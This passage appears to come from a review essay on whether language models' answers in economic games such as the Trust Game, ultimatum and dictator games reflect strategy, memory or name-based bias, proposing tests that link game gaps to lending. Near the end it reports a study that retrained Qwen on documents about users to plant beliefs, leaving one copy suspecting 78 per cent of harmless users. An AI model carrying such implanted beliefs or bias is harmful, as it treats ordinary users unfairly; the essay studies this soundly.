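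A better explanation may be that bias is rarer when the rest of the prompt largely determines the answer. In the manager and babysitter scenarios, where bias was rare, character ratings and demographics together accounted for 56 to 84 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. The figure was 23 to 64 per cent for loans and only 6 to 26 per cent for donations. Models give few hours to a babysitter described as incompetent and dishonest, whatever their gender, but the prompt gives no guide to how large a business loan should be. The helping stories fit this pattern too, as names mattered least where nearly every model gave the same verdict.

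This explanation came after the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, the Trust Game should be unusually sensitive to names, because the prompt usually gives no other information about the trustee. A bank's file on a loan applicant contains far more, so a model that reads it might show a smaller gap than in the game.

### Whether one score predicts another

There is some evidence that a model's general tendencies carry over from an artificial task to a more natural one. Fish and colleagues had models assign workers to jobs, choosing between higher revenue for the company and more equal pay. They then compared the results with Americans' ratings of how politically slanted models' answers seemed. AI developers whose models preferred more equal pay tended to have models rated as leaning further towards the Democrats.

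That comparison covers only four companies, and even a perfect match between their rankings on the two measures would have occurred by chance one time in 24. A second comparison, among OpenAI's models, was consistent with the first. GPT-5 put more weight on revenue than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had, and OpenAI had separately found it less politically biased.

Neither comparison concerns differences between groups of people, and such differences seem to carry over less well. GPT-4o mini lent men $2,700 more than it lent women, but its donations to men and women differed by no more than 10 cents. If the gender gap in a model's loans doesn't predict the gap in its donations, even with the same cue, there is little reason to assume that a gap in the Trust Game would predict either.

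### The missing test

To test directly whether the bias appears outside the game, researchers would need to run the same models and names through both a Trust Game and a realistic lending task. They could use 100 surnames chosen from Census data and human ratings, each with both "Mr." and "Ms."

In the game, the model would play the investor and decide how much of $10 to send. In the lending task, it would read an application with an income, existing debts, a repayment history and a request for $20,000, and decide how much to approve. Every name would appear on the same set of applications, some clearly strong, some borderline and some clearly weak. If names matter most when the right decision is unclear, the gaps between names should be largest on the borderline applications. The model would need to make each decision in a separate conversation.

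In further conversations, the researcher would ask the model how much the trustee would return and how likely the borrower was to repay. If the model's predictions were lower for the same people in both tasks, the same association would probably be affecting both. A second version that states each person's gender and race would show whether a small gap was due to a weak demographic cue.

The researcher could then check whether models with a larger gap in the game also have a larger gap in lending. This takes many models, because with only five the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. With 20, the threshold is about 0.44.

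Comparing names within one model gives more data. If the surnames that receive less in the game also receive smaller loans, the game has some predictive value for that model. Noise in the measurements will make the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the game × reliability in lending)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the names' measured averages that comes from real differences between the names. If it is 0.5 in both tasks, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. The researcher could raise reliability by sampling more answers for each name.

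A correlation across all 100 surnames could still come from class or rarity. The researcher should therefore also calculate the correlation within each racial group and compare the groups' average gaps in the two tasks. If groups with larger gaps in one task also have larger gaps in the other, the Trust Game could serve as a quick first check on a model that a bank is considering. If not, the bank would have to test the model on its own applications, regardless of the game's results.

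## Judging whether the outputs count as strategic behaviour

Calling the amount a model sends "trust", or the amount it returns "reciprocity", implies that the model chose that amount for a reason. A model might write "5" because it has weighed the trustee's likely response, or only because 5 is a common answer.

A model's answers in the Trust Game are behaviour in the loosest sense, meaning what a system regularly does under given conditions. Strategic behaviour must also depend on the payoffs and on what the other player is likely to do, so it should change when either of these changes.

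Xie and colleagues set two conditions for saying a model shows trust. The amount it sends must be above zero and no more than it has, and the reasoning it writes beforehand must explain that amount. The second condition is meant to rule out random amounts. But a model that would also give money away in a dictator game, where nothing can be returned, could meet both conditions without trusting anyone, and written reasoning can justify an amount without having produced it. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found explanations that misused game theory terms. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a one-round game. A better test is to change the game and see whether the amount changes.

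### Responding to incentives

A proposer in the ultimatum game risks rejection and a dictator doesn't, so a model that accounts for that risk should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. They varied the sum from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees and stated in the prompt that the player already had either 493 rupees or nothing. They asked each model 150 times in every condition.

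Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except with the largest sum), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish solution. It almost always gave nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Its written reasoning addressed how little it could offer without risking a rejection.

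A model could fail this test and still be able to think about the responder. The researchers asked only for a number, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to produce an offer at once. They also took the ultimatum instructions from an experiment in India whose wording was meant to draw low offers from people. If the dictator version had no equivalent wording, this could explain part of the reversed gap.

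Passing one test of incentives is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. In the Indian experiment, people offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily in the same way, but it failed the comparison with the dictator game. People's offers also didn't depend reliably on whether they had earned money beforehand. Nine of the ten models offered less if they already had 493 rupees, although the effect was very small in three of them.

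The equivalent test for the Trust Game is Cox's version, in which the recipient can't return any money. In the figures Xie and colleagues compare, people sent 40 per cent less in this version than in the standard game, while GPT-4 sent only 9 per cent less. Smaller models such as Llama2-13B didn't send less. If a model sends the same amount whether or not money can come back, a difference in the amounts it sends to recipients with different names is unlikely to come from different expected returns.

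Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a user, and the opponent was a person or another AI. They found three patterns: near-selfish offers, human-like offers, and "altruistic" offers of well over half. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, but a single model could switch between patterns. A DeepSeek model playing for itself offered a person half, whatever the sum. According to the fitted equation, it offered another AI about 54 per cent of $10 but only 6 per cent of $10,000.

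In four of the six models, the sum at stake and the types of player accounted for at least 84 per cent of the variation in offers, so the answers were far from random. But regular answers can still make no strategic sense. When Gemma 3 advised a user facing an AI, its recommended offer rose from almost nothing at $10 to about 86 per cent at $10,000, and it is hard to think of an aim that would justify both. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 per cent of $10, although as a responder it would have accepted around 2 per cent from an AI.

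Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from training models to be helpful, but all the models they tested had received such training, so they had no model without it for comparison. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the opening round, which fits the explanation, though Teo used a different game and different models.

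### Responding to the other player

A strategic investor should send less to a trustee who kept all the money last time. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested this with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Both players started with 12 points, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. In a single round, the models sent about half of their points, as people did. As trustees, the models returned between 23 and 32 per cent of what they held, compared with 17 per cent for people.

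The models differed more from people when the same two players played six rounds together. The table shows how much the investor's next transfer changed, in percentage points, when the trustee's return was 10 points higher. In the random-end version, a die roll could end the game after any round.

| Investor | Six rounds | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14.3 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
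| Bard | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Claude | −2.3 | −1.4 |

People rewarded a generous trustee, but ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent less. As a trustee, Bard responded very slightly to larger transfers in the six-round game, and in the opposite direction when the game ended at a random point. Ou and colleagues conclude that such reactions were random rather than stable. However, ChatGPT-4 became more consistent when they told it to be selfish or unselfish.

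These chatbots are long out of date, since the researchers used the public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. The human figures come from 82 women in an experiment on testosterone, so they may not represent people in general. A more serious problem is that each request had the model play both sides of five complete games. The model was in effect writing an account of two players, not responding to a separate partner. The weak link between moves may show only that these accounts were unrealistic.

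Xie and colleagues gave the two players separate personas and ran 16 repeated games with GPT-4. They looked for three patterns common among people: trustees usually return more than the investor sent, the return ratio stays fairly stable, and the amounts don't fluctuate much between rounds. The first two patterns each appeared in 14 games, and the third appeared in all 16. However, two players who repeated the same generous amounts every round would also show all three patterns, even if neither took the other's choices into account.

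Giving the model a fixed record of the trustee's past games is a cleaner test. Kumar and colleagues did this with their retrained copies of Qwen3-32B, and both copies sent more after a generous record than after a poor one. But while both sent nothing after three games with poor returns, the copy trained on documents about helpful users sent $4.30 after ten such games, even though it had more evidence that the trustee would keep the money.

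Language models also adjust weakly in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both versions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that six models adapted more slowly than people in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.

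Teo suggests that models reason to a fixed depth. In a well-known guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who assumes that the others will average 50 chooses 33, and one who expects the others to reason that far chooses 22. Economists call the number of these steps the player's level, or k. Teo argues that training ties a level to each type of game, and that the model keeps to that level instead of learning as the game goes on.

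The best evidence for this comes from the shared-fund game. Over ten rounds, people reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens (out of 20) each round, while the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models rose slightly on average at every size tested. The largest model usually went on contributing as before even when the prompt announced the final round, after which there was no future cooperation to protect. Yet when told directly what the others gave, the same model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average contribution, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people. It could respond to the other players' contributions, but it did not do so from round to round.

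The fixed-depth account may describe small models better than large ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on 38 games, and Teo notes that these models did stop cooperating in the last round.

A name test with one round doesn't require the model to learn, but learning matters if a researcher tries to remove a gap between names by adding evidence, such as a record showing that Ms. Baker and Ms. Diallo returned the same amounts in ten earlier games. If the gap remains, the model may have a persistent preference between the names, or it may be bad at using records. Testing the same name with two different records would help to tell which.

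### Familiar games

These games appear in textbooks, research papers and exam answers, so models' training data probably includes many descriptions of them. A model that sends $5 may be repeating the published finding that people send about half. Agreement with human averages is therefore weak evidence that a model decides as people do.

One way to check whether a model is reasoning strategically is to remove the game's familiar wording. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B unnamed tables of payoffs and asked for the best strategies for both players. The model did well on named textbook games but solved only 34 per cent of random games with two options per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the model do worse.

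The random games were also harder, because many required mixing options in exact proportions. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the failure. A simple rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72 per cent of the two-option games. After training on small random games, the model solved 61 per cent of the five-option games, so it could learn a method that carried over to new games.

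Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is even more informative, because reciting the usual answer and calculating the best one then lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 open models. In the altered ultimatum game, responders who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so a responder trying to maximise points should have rejected any offer below 40.

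Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, put its cut-off in the right place. Two others moved theirs part of the way there. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. This looks like recitation, because it matches the cut-off usually reported for people and is not adjusted for the new payoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which fits neither recitation nor calculation.

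The same study found another sign of memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if it were playing the standard game, where players have a reason to defect at the end.

Asking a model whether it recognises the game doesn't show whether it is playing strategically or from memory, because Bin Tareaf found that recognition didn't predict how a model played. Behaviour that looks like recall can also have other causes. In another of his experiments, 24 copies of a model had to settle on a shared name, and the copies of several models agreed from the first meeting, apparently by recalling how such experiments end. But every copy had seen the names in the same order, and agreement took longer when Bin Tareaf shuffled the lists, so part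 of the effect had come from the order. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

There is some evidence that models do more than recite strategies from their training data. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and gives three reasons to think the models were reasoning. They faced new situations, they played in distinct styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature, and their explanations referred to the opponent's moves. The first reason is the strongest. The distinct styles could come from other differences in training, and the models' explanations are unreliable for the reasons already given.

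*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, like people, chose the standard solution less often as games became more complex. The correlation was about −0.4 for most models and −0.44 for people, but only −0.18 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. After the researchers accounted for how strongly the payoffs favoured the solution, only Llama still showed a clear decline, so the original correlations may not show that the models were reasoning through the games.

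The simplest way to alter the Trust Game is to change the multiplier. If the experimenter multiplies the amount sent by m, the investor breaks even when the trustee returns a share of 1/m. That share is one third in the usual game, one sixth if m is 6, and everything if m is 1. A model that sends $5 in all three versions isn't responding to the chance of profit.

A researcher can also fix the return, for example by stating in the prompt that a computer will send back half of the tripled money, whoever the trustee is. A gap in the amounts sent that comes only from beliefs about who will repay should then disappear. If Ms. Diallo still receives less than Ms. Baker, the model is either favouring one of them for another reason or not applying the rule.

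*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a more general method to seven tasks, including the Trust Game. The method fits a statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions of a game, then tests how well it predicts the choices under a new description. If the predictions are accurate, the language model probably has a stable tendency and isn't just reacting to one familiar text.

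The names that Fish and colleagues used could be familiar too. They come from a famous hiring experiment, so a model could have recognised a test for bias and treated the names equally. There is no evidence that this happened, but new names would make it less likely.

### Imaginary money and repeated samples

The students in the Belgian Trust Game had only a one in 50 chance of receiving the money, but their choices could still cost them some. A model has nothing to gain or lose, so its answers can't show how much it would give up to be fair. When it offers a smaller share of $10,000 than of $10, it is responding to a number in the prompt, not to the prospect of losing thousands of dollars.

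Gao and Raffo left out payment and consider it an advantage that models need no incentive to take part. But payment also makes generosity costly, which is why economists take a large transfer as evidence of trust or kindness. Without that cost, a model may give a generous answer only because it sounds best.

Repeated answers from one model also aren't a sample of different investors. Ou and colleagues found that people's transfers had twice the standard deviation of each chatbot's. In the guessing game, Teo found that each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's spread across several levels of reasoning. A higher temperature widened the clusters without creating new ones. Combining different models and settings raised one measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. But a similar spread doesn't mean the answers vary for the same reasons.

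A model's average gap can match that of human investors without showing how many of them discriminate. Suppose 20 out of 100 human investors send Ms. Diallo $5 less than they send Ms. Baker, and the other 80 treat them alike. The average gap is $1. A model could produce the same gap by shifting a little probability from high amounts to low ones in every game. A researcher could not conclude from the model's results that one investor in five discriminates.

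### Arguments for and against calling it behaviour

The best-known argument for treating these outputs as behaviour comes from Xie and colleagues, who claim that GPT-4 closely matches human patterns of trust. They examined what changes the decision as well as the average amounts. GPT-4's personas responded to the possibility of returns and were more willing to trust when told the trustee was more likely to be fair. They also preferred relying on a person to gambling. When both options had a 46 per cent chance of success, 72 per cent of personas relied on the person and 21 per cent gambled, compared with 54 and 29 per cent of people.

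A model that had only memorised "send half" would not show these effects, so they are better evidence of strategic behaviour than an average that matches people's. But GPT-4's effects matched people's more in direction than in size. The difference between relying on a person and gambling was twice as large for GPT-4 as for people (51 points compared with 25), while making returns impossible had a much smaller effect on GPT-4 than on people. Xie and colleagues also based their tests on published experiments, so the results may have been in GPT-4's training data.

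A more practical argument is that a model's outputs can have real effects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* points out that people increasingly use models as agents to negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes. If software pays out the amount a model writes, the other party receives real money, so it makes sense to study what the model does even if nobody knows whether it has anything like a motive.

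Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, makes the opposing case. The argument starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people can't work out the ideal choice in full and rely on shortcuts instead. If S is the choice that game theory recommends and δ is the effect of human limits, then

human choice = S + δ

model's choice = S

In the ultimatum game, for example, S is to accept any positive offer, and δ is people's tendency to reject low ones. Teo argues that a model playing a well-known game retrieves S from its training text and never goes through the limited reasoning that produces δ in people. On this view, a prompt that makes a model act fair-minded only leads it to retrieve examples of fair-minded people.

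The equation doesn't fit the evidence well. In the Trust Game, the textbook solution, S, is to send nothing, but models routinely send half or more. In the ultimatum game, S is to offer almost nothing, but Llama 3.2 3B offered 67.9 per cent on average. Teo's own review lists many results in which models were fairer or more cooperative than people. These models may be retrieving something, but not the textbook solution. If retrieval can mean recalling either that solution or a story about kindness, the theory is compatible with almost any amount sent or offered.

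Teo proposes tests that could prove the theory wrong. One is to word the same game in at least five ways. Human departures from S should stay stable, while retrieved answers should change with the wording. The theory also predicts that people, but not models, depart further from S when they face an identifiable person than when they face an anonymous group. The paper contains no new experiments, but existing results show that models react to who the other player is. GPT-4 sent different amounts to men and women, and DeepSeek offered a person more than an AI when the sum was large.

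The claim that models only retrieve answers is harder to defend for models that reason before answering. Teo accepts that these models compute, but argues that they are limited by computing power and the length of text they can handle, whereas people are limited by memory, attention and emotion. Teo may be right about the limits, but accepting that these models compute means giving up the claim that they only retrieve. Computation also fits Bin Tareaf's result, in which the only reasoning model was also the only model to follow the new payoffs fully.

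### What a gap between names still shows

Even if every amount is only a prediction of text, a model that reliably gives Ms. Baker 40 cents more than Ms. Diallo, and does the same with many similar surnames, still has a measurable disparity in its outputs. A company that pays out what the model writes will pay Ms. Diallo less, whether or not the model has beliefs. The Wei study needs the least reinterpretation because it already asked for predictions about Mr. Burns.

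Stronger claims need evidence that the gap alone can't provide.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model gives these surnames less in this prompt | none, if the gap holds across names and repeated runs |
| It does so because it expects them to return less | lower predicted returns, and a gap that shrinks when the return is fixed |
| It would give them less whatever they returned | a gap that remains when returns are fixed or impossible, from a model that demonstrably follows the rules |
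| Real investors would also give them less | the same game with real investors |

Even a claim about how much money the model expects back doesn't establish that it has a motive in the human sense. "Expects" can simply mean that the model's predictions and transfers change together. To say that a model dislikes a group, researchers would need evidence from many situations, including ones that don't look like economic games.

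Kumar and colleagues show how to look for a model's beliefs outside the game. Using simple facts about cities and Spanish translations, they found a pattern in the original Qwen's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, then applied it to claims about AI users. In each retrained copy, the claims from its own training documents registered as more true than the alternatives. The copies still gave different estimates of users' motives after a system message told them their training had contained false information. When ordinary users made harmless requests, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of them, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models.

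These results are much better evidence of beliefs than transfers are, and the two didn't always match. Training Qwen on text about exploitative users lowered its score on a standard questionnaire about trust in other people. Yet the trained copy sent strangers more money than the original Qwen did when it had no record of them. OLMo sent less after the same training, as expected. A researcher who had only Qwen's transfers would have concluded that the training had made it more trusting.
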